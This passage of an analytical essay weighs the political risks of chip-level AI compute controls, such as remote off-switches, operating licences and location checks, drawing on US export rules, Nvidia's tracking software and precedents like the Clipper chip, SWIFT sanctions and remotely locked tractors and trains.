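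Only a few people would hold this power. In one version that Aarne and Petrie discuss, the government of the country where a chip operates signs a separate licence for each device. They acknowledge that this would give the government substantially more power over individual users, and that it could abuse that power. Requiring several governments to agree before any chip stops would spread the power further, but still among a small number of offices. Ansari regards the main objection to remote disabling as political rather than technical, because a remote switch-off creates a single point of leverage that many states would find unacceptable. Cloud companies already have a similar power because they can cut off customers. Sastry and colleagues observed in 2024 that these companies did not seem to use it for political or ideological ends, but said they might in future.

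The more others rely on AI, the more power a keyholder could gain. Suppose a country produces 5% of its output with chips that a foreign government can halt, and would need three years to replace them. A halt would cost it about 15% of one year's output, a painful but survivable loss. If the share rises to 40%, the same halt would cost more than a full year's output, and the country might accept almost any demand to avoid it. The keyholder's power would grow eightfold without any change to the chips or the rules.

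The stakes are higher when armies depend on AI. Aarne and Petrie note in a footnote that if a country's military is largely AI-based, whoever controls its AI systems will have de facto control of the country. They see this as a reason for hardware guarantees, which could help keep armed forces under democratic, civilian command. Critics can accept the premise but conclude that chip-level controls are dangerous. Someone who could halt some units' chips and leave others running would decide which units could fight, even though the off-switch would not let them give orders to a drone. Governments would probably refuse to let a rival hold such a switch over their forces, so the greater danger may be a leader who holds one over their own army.

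A keyholder who wants to misuse the switch also needs an excuse, and could find one in a crisis by claiming to have detected the dangerous AI that the switch exists to stop. Outsiders would struggle to check this, because evidence about a model's hacking or weapons skills is often secret. Governments would also probably write the rules for the switch during an emergency, when legislatures often grant broad powers quickly. Alexander, answering people who find Plan A too restrictive, points out that nobody expects governments to adopt it right away. Even in the plan's own scenario, it stays politically out of reach until 2028 or 2029, when a runaway acceleration of AI is plainly close.

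The Fable 5 ban is the closest thing to a test of this premise, and it partly supports both sides. The US government did switch off a leading model when it became alarmed, but it lifted the ban within months, so ordinary politics and bargaining could still reverse the decision.

Finally, owners could not easily disable the controls on chips they had already installed. Ansari describes a design with thousands of independent security blocks spread across the chip, each of which shuts off a piece of essential logic unless it keeps receiving permission. An owner would have to defeat a great many of them. Switching to different chips would take years, because new hardware is slow to design and even slower to replace what is already in use. Sastry and colleagues expect restrictions on sales to China to strengthen the country's incentive to build a supply chain without American involvement, although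 they think this would be incredibly challenging. The switch would therefore become less effective over time, which would give a keyholder tempted to use it a reason to do so early.

Downloading a model would also give little protection against a shutdown. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are one of the main ways poorer countries can gain their own AI capacity, since smaller versions run on conventional servers. Those smaller models would keep working during a shutdown, but the largest need the chips that the off-switch controls, no matter who has the weights. Gomes nonetheless favours chip-level attestation as a way to make open models safer without banning them.

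These premises show that a keyholder could do serious harm, but not that it could gain lasting control. A country whose AI stops for a month still has its government, its army and its voters. Supporters of chip-level controls argue, however, that a lead of a few months could become permanent once AI systems do most AI research. If they are right, a keyholder could gain lasting control by halting a rival's chips long enough to create such a lead. If two rivals were level in January and one halted the other's chips until July while keeping its own running, it would be six months ahead. A rival with its own keys could retaliate by halting the first one's chips, but countries and companies without keys could not. Anyone who doubts that short leads become permanent has less reason to fear either a temporary halt or the race that the controls are supposed to prevent.

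### Open use, threats and selective denial

If a keyholder halted a whole country's chips, the shutdown would be public. Other customers would start looking for chips without a switch, and the target's allies might retaliate. Because of these consequences, open use is probably the least likely kind of misuse outside a war.

Threatening a shutdown is easier than carrying one out. The keyholder can tell a government or company in private what it wants and what will happen if it is refused. If the threat succeeds, the chips keep running and the public may never hear of it, so a count of shutdowns would understate the switch's power. The mutual veto that Aarne and Petrie describe gives lagging states the same kind of leverage. A threat made to gain territory, or to keep a company quiet about a scandal, would work the same way.

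Selective denial means renewing almost everyone's licence and withholding a few. It works only if licences are tied to particular devices or owners and there is a record of who has which chip. A government could withhold licences from a news organisation, the company that does an opposition party's computing, or a business that competes with a minister's friends, and blame an unfinished audit. Most users would notice nothing, so the victim would have few allies and would struggle to prove a motive. Some designs would make this harder, for instance by tying licences to a region instead of a device.

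Governments can also deny access selectively by legal order. TIMEWELL, a Japanese company, relays a report that on 12 June 2026 the US government directed major AI companies to suspend foreign nationals' access to their most capable models. Such an order depends on companies to identify those users and turn them away. A government that issued licences itself could cut off a data centre without their help.

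### Who makes the argument

Several people who warn about off-switches have a commercial or political stake in the issue. Sastry and colleagues are unusual because they raise the problem in a survey that explains why governments should consider using compute to govern AI. Some of them worked at OpenAI, which rules on compute would affect, but their warning counts against the approach their own survey presents. Besides the dangers of manipulation and capture, they point out that systems for monitoring compute can concentrate information in places that attract attackers. They recommend reserving controls on compute for risks that justify acting before any harm occurs, and periodically reviewing which technologies the controls cover.

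Castro wrote in March 2024 for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank within the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, whose donors include technology companies. Much of his case concerns American sales, which he expects kill switches to hurt by raising costs, frightening foreign customers and sending business to competitors abroad. His comparison with American worries about foreign technology is harder to dismiss as self-interest. US officials had recently raised the possibility that China could remotely disable connected cars on American roads and cranes in American ports. A foreign buyer who applied the same standard to American chips would reject an off-switch, and Castro thinks even close allies might.

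In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, sets out the company's position that built-in kill switches would create single points of failure and would be a "gift to hackers". He compares a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs as U.S. mulls*, Nvidia published the statement in English and Chinese in August 2025, a week after Chinese regulators had summoned its executives over possible tracking features in the H20, a chip for the Chinese market. Nvidia had more money at stake than any other critic, and had recently disclosed that the halt in H20 sales had cut its revenue forecast by about $8 billion.

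Reber directs much of his criticism at controls that operate without the user's knowledge or consent. A published licensing system that buyers accepted in advance would avoid that part of the objection, though it would still be a single point of failure. He also lists medical scanners and air-traffic radar among the equipment that uses Nvidia's processors, which shows how widely people already depend on them. But most proposals cover only high-end data-centre chips and would not affect much of that equipment.

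TRT World reports that China's main cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about whether location features could work as backdoors giving the United States access to secure systems, which Nvidia denies. The Chinese government is trying to reduce its dependence on American chips, so suspicion of them also serves its industrial policy. The regulator was objecting to American control of the chips. Under Plan A, China could halt chips too, which would answer its complaint but not the same complaint from other foreign buyers, such as India or Brazil.

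Nvidia's resistance to tracking has since weakened. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that lets customers monitor their chips and can show where the chips are. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, says Nvidia's representatives told him in private that the company could meet proposed rules on chip location, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). A trade association that includes Nvidia had called those rules potentially unworkable. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud providers would have to use Fleet Intelligence. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that Nvidia's revenue from chip sales to Chinese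 data centres was near zero by then, so it had fewer Chinese sales to lose.

Critics can cite recent events as evidence that mild controls lead to stronger ones. An optional tracking tool became compulsory for some customers within a year. Foster plans a bill in 2027 that would make each advanced processor verify a licence before it comes online, and *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that governments could require new AI chips to prove their location securely in order to function. However, tracking cannot stop a chip, and Nvidia has not endorsed a kill switch. At the start of December 2026, the location bill was still before Congress and Foster had not yet introduced his licensing bill.

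Some opponents of chip-level controls have no commercial interest in the matter and agree that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. They object that people who want to slow AI often present a choice between a large risk of extinction and a harmless delay, when the method of delay could itself do harm. Whoever ran a strict system of control over the world's compute would have great power and might use it to make an authoritarian government permanent, especially at a time when many democracies are weakening. If the controls lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by *a* and raise the chance of permanent authoritarian rule by *b*, they help only when *a* is greater than *b*, assuming the two outcomes are equally bad. Some of these opponents think permanent tyranny could be worse than extinction, because it could involve vast suffering, so they would require a much larger *a*. Nobody can measure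 either number, but leaving *b* out of the comparison amounts to assuming it is zero.

### The Clipper chip

Reber's main historical example of built-in controls going wrong is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted telephone calls using a method designed by the National Security Agency. The government kept a copy of each chip's key so that investigators with legal authority could listen to calls. It gave half of each key to the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the other half to a branch of the Treasury.

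In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way around the system. Each call included a block of data that investigators needed to find the right key, and the receiving chip tested this block with a 16-bit checksum. A user could try random blocks until one passed, which would take about 65,000 attempts on average. The call would then have strong encryption, but investigators could not use the block to find the key. Few people outside government bought Clipper devices, and the programme faded within a few years.

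Reber treats the episode as proof that built-in access is a mistake, but it provides little evidence about abuse, because Clipper was never used widely enough to show whether officials would have gone beyond authorised wiretaps. The weakness Blaze found helped users escape control, whereas critics of AI off-switches fear that users would have no escape. Buyers could also ignore Clipper because other encryption was available, some of it free, while buyers of advanced AI chips have very few alternatives.

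Two agencies each held half of every key, but both answered to the same president, so splitting the keys offered little protection against a president determined to misuse them. A licensing system that needed signatures from two ministries of one government would have the same flaw.

### Payment networks and data

In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019) examined networks that had spread widely. International networks often grow around a few hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub can exploit it in two ways. It can watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. Their main example for data is the United States, whose intelligence agencies used the central position of American internet companies to collect foreign communications.

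Their main example for payments is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative owned by banks, which carries the messages banks use to arrange international transfers. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT data to trace the financing of terrorism. In 2012, following pressure from Washington and a European Union order, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks over Iran's nuclear programme. It readmitted many of them in 2016 under the nuclear deal. In 2018 the United States left the deal and threatened penalties, and SWIFT suspended some of the banks again, although European governments wanted to preserve the deal. In 2022 the European Union required SWIFT to disconnect several Russian banks after the invasion of Ukraine.

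A messaging service had become a source of intelligence and then a repeated instrument of sanctions. Many people consider each step justified, which is part of what worries critics of off-switches, because a series of defensible exceptions can turn a tool into something its builders never proposed. The 2018 suspension also shows that Washington could make SWIFT, which operated under European law, act against European policy by threatening to punish it.

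Like AI chips, SWIFT has few substitutes and is subject to the laws of a few states. A chip off-switch would be more powerful in some respects. Losing SWIFT made foreign payments slow and costly, but banks inside Iran and Russia could still serve their domestic customers. Switching off AI chips would stop work inside the country as well. Russia and China responded to the danger of exclusion by building their own messaging systems, which is far easier than building an independent supply of advanced chips. Exclusion had mixed results. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, of which the SWIFT ban was only one, but it remained an independent state. Russia continued its war in Ukraine. The SWIFT case therefore supports the fear that governments would expand the use of an off-switch and might win concessions with it, but gives much less support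 to the fear that they could dominate other countries.

### Tractors and trains

Manufacturers and dealers already disable some expensive equipment remotely. In May 2022 CNN reported that Russian troops had taken farm machinery worth almost $5 million from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, an occupied Ukrainian city, and had moved some of it to Chechnya. When the thieves tried to use the machines, they found that the dealer had locked them remotely. Few people would call this misuse, because the dealer was responding to theft. Supporters of licensed AI chips have a similar case in mind, where valuable equipment ends up with someone who has no right to it.

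In a less benign case in Poland, several trains built by Newag would not start in 2022 after an independent workshop had serviced them. The workshop hired the security research group Dragon Sector, which reported in 2023 that the trains' software contained the coordinates of competing workshops and instructions to immobilise trains that had stood there for some time. Newag denied installing such code. If the researchers were right, someone had used a hidden location check to take business away from competitors, and the railway at first could not tell a lockout from a breakdown.

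The trains are the closer parallel to selective denial. An AI chip that stopped working outside a permitted region would be similar, and its owner might also mistake deliberate denial for a fault. But the trains belonged to a few regional operators who could run other trains, and the workshop was able to bring in experts to inspect the software. An open-source design, such as the one planned for flexHEG's guarantee processor, would make such hidden instructions much easier to find, but a keyholder could still openly refuse a licence.

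### The comparison with ordinary regulation

Alexander responds to talk of dystopia by arguing that governments regulate many industries strictly without becoming tyrannies. He compares Plan A with American rules on controlled substances, such as the sedative Xanax. Factories that make these drugs and pharmacies that sell them must register with the government and accept inspections. Pharmacies must also show that they are secure against theft and record each sale in a database that doctors can consult. The system annoys doctors and patients and sometimes causes shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and most people who do not make, sell or take the drugs never notice the rules. Alexander estimates that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile to the 95th among American industries in how irritating its regulation is.

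He recognises that enforcement can do wider damage. The American ban on cocaine led to no-knock raids, street searches and violent cartels. AI chips should be easier to police than cocaine, since a few large companies make them in a small number of factories. The comparison with medicines is persuasive for registries, inspections, resale rules and security standards. Such rules give governments information and a right to punish, but governments still need inspectors, prosecutors and courts to use them.

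Alexander lists the remote halt among Plan A's rules, but his comparison with controlled substances includes nothing like it. The nearest equivalent is probably the Drug Enforcement Administration's power to suspend a company's registration immediately when it finds an imminent danger to public health. That power can close a business quickly, and it has not produced a dictatorship. But it applies only within the United States, and a company can ask a court to lift the suspension. If the company defies the suspension, agents have to go to the building to enforce it. A chip without a licence would stop working wherever it was, and its owner would have to contest the halt after the machines were already off.

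Registries also become more dangerous when combined with the power to halt chips. A government with both could switch off the chips of particular owners. Without the halt, it would have to rely on ordinary enforcement, and without the registry, it would have difficulty singling anyone out. Plan A includes both, so showing that each rule is acceptable separately does not show that the whole package is acceptable.

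Supporters of controls on AI chips sometimes cite uranium as another precedent. Opponents reply that uranium in large quantities has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, so a government can supervise it up to the power station without monitoring the people who use the electricity. AI chips are general-purpose, and no known method singles out the dangerous uses while keeping nearly everyone else's work private. This objection is strong against rules about what people may do with AI, but weaker against a limit on the size of training runs, which a chip could help verify without revealing what the model was for.

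## How concentrated control over chips already is

The power an off-switch would add depends on how concentrated control over AI chips already is. A few companies own most of the chips, and the US government largely decides which foreign buyers can get the most advanced ones, so part of the power that critics fear exists today.

Suppose a university in Brazil wants 5,000 advanced AI chips. The supplier needs an American licence, and a US rule of November 2026 singles out Brazil as one of five countries with a high risk of diversion, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If Washington refuses, the university can rent computing time, probably from an American cloud company that could later cut it off. If ownership were dispersed and trade free, the university could choose among several makers, and nobody could interfere with its machines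 afterwards. A location check on the chips would let officials confirm that they were still in Brazil, which adds little to the power Washington used when it granted the licence. An operating licence would let someone abroad stop machines that the university had paid for and installed. Someone who compares these controls with dispersed ownership and free trade will object to both, but someone who compares them with the present situation has much more reason to object to the operating licence.

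### Who owns and uses AI compute

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute, measured in operations per second, at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, equal to some 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, and their share had been falling.

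The companies that build the most capable AI often rent their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives central estimates of how many H100-equivalents each was using at the end of 2025: about 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. Together, these are about 30% of the world total implied by Google's share. The ranges are wide, with DeepMind's running from 1 million to 2.5 million. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so a few cloud companies could already stop most of both developers' work by ending contracts.

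Shares by country are less certain. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) gives the most familiar figures, about 75% of AI compute for the United States, 15% for China and 5% for the European Union. They come from Epoch AI's count of known computing clusters in May 2025, which covered perhaps a tenth of the world's AI compute. A chart in the *Blueprint* shows 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other G7 countries, or about 1.4 million in all. A few months later, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total that chipmakers had sold at more than 15 million.

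The two estimates of China's share, 15% by location and 5% by ownership, count different things, so they don't show that its share fell by two thirds. The newer estimate, by ownership, counts chips that companies based in China bought, wherever those chips are, and leaves out smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. Epoch AI thinks smuggling may have been significant but probably fell well short of the millions of chips needed to close the gap. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same ownership data but measures electrical power instead of operations, which gives China about 11%, presumably because Chinese chips do less work per watt. Any figure between 5% and 15% is defensible, depending on what it measures, and all of them leave the United States far ahead.

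Abecassis and colleagues argue that countries other than the United States and China must already choose between depending on American or Chinese AI and falling behind economically and militarily. Like the European Council on Foreign Relations, they want middle powers to pool their resources, including computing capacity that they own. But if the pooled chips needed foreign licences to operate, owning them would not give the middle powers control, and they would still depend on whoever issued the licences.

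### Who designs and makes the chips

Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Nvidia's rivals are growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which helps produce Google's TPU chips, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter. Those shipments equalled about 40% of the compute Google owned at the end of 2025.

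TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip, including those designed by Nvidia's competitors, according to Stanford HAI. Huawei is the main exception. It has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of new AI computing power in China, at least on paper, but it supplies a small part of the world's total. Its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

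Each of these stages is far more concentrated than most industries, but no single party can cut off access to all chips. TSMC can decline to make new ones, Nvidia can decline to sell them, and Google can turn away a cloud customer, who may then go to Microsoft. An off-switch that covered every chip would give these separate decisions to whoever held its keys. A critic can therefore accept all the ownership figures and still think the switch would concentrate power much further.

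### American power before a sale

US law lets the Commerce Department block or allow exports of advanced chips without consulting Congress, according to The Standard. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has used this authority both to loosen and to tighten controls. In January 2026 it stopped refusing sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China by default and began judging each application separately. Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* (2026) lists the conditions, including testing by an independent American laboratory, proof that American buyers have enough supply, and safeguards against remote use by others. In May, BIS confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies also need a licence, wherever they operate, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and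 Macau* (2026).

Nvidia sets its own conditions on sales. It has indicated that it will not sell to customers who rent more than half of their processors to Chinese companies, according to CNBC reporting cited in ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

A seller's leverage normally ends at delivery, after which it can only refuse the next order or go to court.

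### American power after a sale

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them. In the mid-2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced chips, in part because data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS released a rule against this on 16 November 2026, which took effect three days later.

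Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is less than 0.01% of the world's AI compute. The limit also applies across linked data centres, so an operator cannot stay under it by splitting a customer's work among them. If a data centre will not provide information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

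The rule also covers chips already installed. If a data centre in Malaysia takes on a large Chinese customer, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer of the chips, which needs a licence even though the chips haven't moved. Operators already serving such customers have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain one.

BIS may lack the authority for this. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), notes that BIS used to advise companies that renting out computing power fell outside its rules, because the provider shipped nothing to the customer. BIS had also lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it explicit power over such rentals, apparently because it thought it needed the law. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate has not. Nvidia now supports writing the authority into law, CBS News reports.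 If WilmerHale's doubts are justified, an agency gave itself power over installed chips around the world by reinterpreting the word "transfer". That would be some reason to doubt that legal limits will restrain a future keyholder.

An operator abroad could still ignore the rule and keep its machines running. BIS could then respond with penalties that threaten future trade. It could refuse the operator new chips, and it has said that it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion by imposing import restrictions or adding names to the Entity List, its trade blacklist.

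### Bills that would locate chips

Congress may soon require location checks. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that in early December 2026 the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include three chip bills in the final version of the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet voted on that version, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the three will probably become law. The Trump administration has helped draft the bills but has not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

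One of the three, the Chip Security Act, would make the Commerce Department require a way of checking whether exported AI chips have been diverted. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached a forbidden user. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the department a year to act. It also allows several methods, according to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Chips could report their location, or auditors could visit periodically and count them, so the department could satisfy the Act without any chip-level control. Rehman, who has no legal training, sensibly objects that an operator who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand.

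Chips that report their own location are harder to cheat, and a September 2026 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that they are also the cheapest option, according to Infobae. Infobae also notes that the main limit of the Chip Security Act is that it would show where a diverted chip was but provide no way to disable it. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the Act directs the Commerce Department to study further safeguards against theft and misuse. That study might recommend stronger measures.

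The other two bills restrict sales. For at least 18 months, the AI Overwatch Act would block exports to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation. It also includes its own provisions on remote access and would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to export rules, which would take some power from the president, mainly the power to loosen restrictions. The Match Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to stop selling China the machines that make advanced chips.

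Some supporters of verification hope it could replace export bans, but in this package Congress would adopt tracking and tighter bans together. Current US policy is therefore a fairly good guide to the effects of adding location checks to existing restrictions, but not to the effects of adopting them in exchange for more open trade.

### Nvidia's tracking tool

Nvidia will require some foreign cloud companies to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. An open-source program on the customer's servers reads data from the chips and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). On the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the software also uses attestation to confirm that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. The program can only read data, so Nvidia cannot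 use it to slow or stop a chip.

In early November 2026, the requirement applied only to cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. By the end of the month, Nvidia had extended it to "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in AI, everywhere outside the United States, and had promised visits to check that delivered chips were still in place. It gave no timetable, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for customers who refuse.

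The software still covers a small share of Nvidia's total computing power. Nvidia says it runs on more than 100,000 data-centre processors. Stanford HAI estimates the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, and Nvidia's chips make up over 60% of that, or more than 10 million. If the covered processors were all H100s, they would make up about 1% of Nvidia's total. Even if each were as powerful as five H100s, the share would be below 5%.

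### What an operating licence would add

The rule on remote access, the Chip Security Act and Fleet Intelligence all give someone in the United States more information about chips abroad, or more legal grounds to complain about their use. Representative Foster's planned bill, which would require an advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting, could go further, depending on how often the chip had to check. A single check at installation would work like an export licence that is harder to evade, and the owner would be free of it afterwards. If the chip had to check every month, the licence would be an operating licence, and its issuer would have power over the chip for as long as anyone used it.

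Refusing to sell a country new chips already gives the seller a lot of power while supply is growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. After one year without new chips, a country that would otherwise have kept pace with this growth would have 1/3.3, or 30%, of the compute it would have had, and after two years 9%. An operating licence would let the keyholder cut off the country's existing chips as well, and do so immediately.

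If growth slowed to 1.3-fold a year, a sales ban would leave the country with 77% of the computing power it would otherwise have had after one year and 59% after two. It could tolerate that for a long time, but an off-switch would still disable all its computing power at once. Operating licences therefore add the least power beyond that of export bans during a boom, when governments are most likely to introduce such licences, and add more as the market matures.

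Unlike a sales ban, a halt would also interrupt the AI services that hospitals and banks already use. That difference matters more for blackmail than the share of compute does.

### How quickly a new control would spread

Governments might require a control only in new chips and leave existing ones alone. Growth would still bring most compute under it within a few years. Set the installed compute at the start to 1 and let it grow by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years the total is *g*^*t*, and the old chips make up at most 1 of that, since some will have worn out. The covered share is then at least

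1 − 1/*g*^*t*.

| Yearly growth in installed compute | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 33% | 56% | 70% |
| 2.5-fold | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| 3.3-fold | 70% | 91% | 97% |

The 3.3-fold estimate is for total installed compute, as the formula requires, but it includes an exceptional surge in 2023. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If additions keep growing at 2.5-fold, growth in the total will gradually slow to the same rate. The middle row is therefore the safer guide to the next few years.

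These figures assume that every new chip carries the control. If a share *s* of new compute comes from makers outside the scheme, the covered share falls to (1 − *s*)(1 − 1/*g*^*t*). Huawei is the most obvious of these makers. No source gives its share of future production, but China's share of world compute gives a rough range. With *g* at 2.5 and *s* at 5%, coverage after two years is 80% instead of 84%. It falls to 71% if *s* is 15%, the share that Europe 2031 assumes for China in 2031. Tighter bans on sales to China would probably raise *s*, because Chinese companies would buy more from Huawei.

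Coverage depends more on a scheme's legal scope than on Huawei. If only Nvidia's chips carried the control, and Nvidia kept 60% of the market, coverage after two years would be about 50%. The Chip Security Act would apply only to exported chips. In the May 2025 count, about 10% of compute was outside both the United States and China. If new chips go to the same places, the Act would cover only about 8% of the world's compute after two years, and almost none of the compute that American companies use at home. Such a law could help enforce export bans, but it could not support an agreement that also required the United States to prove its restraint.

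The table counts from when the first controlled chips ship, which for most controls is probably years away. Location checks could arrive sooner. Recent Nvidia chips already contain the key needed to prove their identity, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* includes one estimate that a firmware update could add the check in as little as six months. An update could also reach chips already in use, so coverage might grow faster than the table shows.

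Even a control that covers most chips can leave a great deal of compute uncontrolled. If a control on new chips had begun when the world had 17.1 million H100-equivalents, the exempt chips would have had nearly ten times the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Most of them would have belonged to the five American companies that own 71% of AI compute. After two years of 2.5-fold annual growth, those companies' exempt chips would still provide up to 11% of the world's compute, while a company that entered the market after the start date would have none. A control that exempted old chips would therefore restrict newcomers more than the dominant companies until the old chips wore out or became too slow to matter.

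## How much power each kind of control gives, in use and when broken

A company that receives an order to shut down its data centre can obey, go to court or ignore the order. Some chip-level controls leave the company all of these options, while others take effect whatever it decides. The controls also differ in who gains if someone breaks them.

| Control | Power of whoever runs it | Can the owner refuse? | Can it target one user? | If it fails |
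|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Learn roughly where a chip is | Yes, and the chip keeps running | Only through penalties outside the chip | Smuggled chips seem to be where they should be |
| Verification-only control | Ask for proof about past work | Yes, and the chip keeps running | Only through penalties outside the chip | A cheat can hide forbidden work until someone finds out, after which rivals can drop their own limits at once |
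| Ruleset | Change what every chip will run, given enough signatures | No | Rarely, though a rule can fall mainly on one country | Whoever escapes gains an advantage over everyone still bound |
| Operating licence | Stop a chip by withholding its renewal | No | Yes, if each licence belongs to one device or owner | A thief with the keys can run any chip, and losing the keys stops every chip |

A ruleset that names no country can still affect some countries more than others, because countries use different chips and models. Aarne and Petrie point out that a group of states with enough votes could slow down a type of chip used mainly in one country, perhaps to make a leading developer share its technology.

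O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chip designers might also use the controls to enforce their own terms of service. Some customers have bought large numbers of Nvidia's gaming processors and linked them to train AI, which Nvidia's terms forbid. If Nvidia could detect this, it could push those customers towards its more expensive data-centre chips. A control that governments wanted for safety could therefore give a dominant chipmaker more power over its customers.

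### Punishing a refusal to verify

Aarne and Petrie argue that verification-only controls would not significantly increase a government's ability to abuse its power, because such controls cannot directly restrict anything. Chip owners would always know what they were proving and could refuse unlawful demands. Governments might find it somewhat easier to require reports, but a state intent on surveillance already has good tools for it.

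Aarne and Petrie also explain that verification works only if people face some punishment for refusing it. This could be a fine, a trade restriction or, between states, the end of an agreement. The coercion comes from outside the chip, so their claim depends on whether verification makes outside pressure more effective.

Chips that can prove compliance without revealing anything else would probably give a government more power to enforce its rules, because companies would lose a good excuse for refusing inspection. Suppose a government asks 100 AI companies to prove that they stayed under a limit on training, and 60 refuse because an audit would expose trade secrets. Only five of the 60 have broken the limit, but the government cannot tell which five, and punishing all 60 would be expensive and unpopular. With such chips, the other 55 would have little reason to refuse. If only the five violators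 still refused, the government could punish them all at little expense.

Such proofs would also make a bad demand easier to enforce. The flexHEG designs include proofs about training data, so a government could require companies to prove that they had not trained on banned books. American officials already treat a data centre's silence about its customers as evidence under the November 2026 rule on remote access.

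The owner of a verification-only chip still has an important protection. Its machines keep running while a court hears the case, and the government has to impose the penalty openly, through officials who might object. Aarne and Petrie are right that these controls add no direct power to stop anyone, but they understate how much the controls could help a government that can already punish. Between countries, the controls would mostly help the chip supplier, which can demand proof as a condition of the next sale.

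Owners also need assurance that a verification-only chip will stay that way. Petrie and Aarne list the ability to control an accelerator (an AI chip) among the goals of a full flexHEG system. A state that installed the full system just to verify an agreement would also install hardware that could enforce one, and a firmware update might be enough to turn enforcement on. A chip with no means of blocking work would be safer, and its enclosure could be simpler.

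Hidden chips create pressure to add an off-switch anyway. A government could report some of its chips missing and secretly move them to an undeclared data centre, where they would escape verification. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could rebuild confidence by denying operating licences to the missing chips. This use is narrow and reasonable, but it works only if every chip needs a licence, including the ones that never went missing.

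### Work that nobody can block

A guarantee that some computation will always be possible would limit what keyholders can do. Under a baseline ruleset, which Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights, a chip whose current rules had expired would fall back to a permanent minimum instead of shutting down. The minimum they describe could let a chip run anything if it could confirm that it was part of a small cluster with a limited network connection. Larger clusters could run work that the authorities had approved in the past, such as answering questions with a model they had found safe.

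The baseline would protect ordinary users from blackmail. If a country relied on foreign-controlled chips for 40% of its output and needed three years to replace them, a complete shutdown would cost it about 120% of one year's output. If the baseline kept three quarters of that work going, the loss would fall to 30%, which is still severe, but the threat would be much easier to resist.

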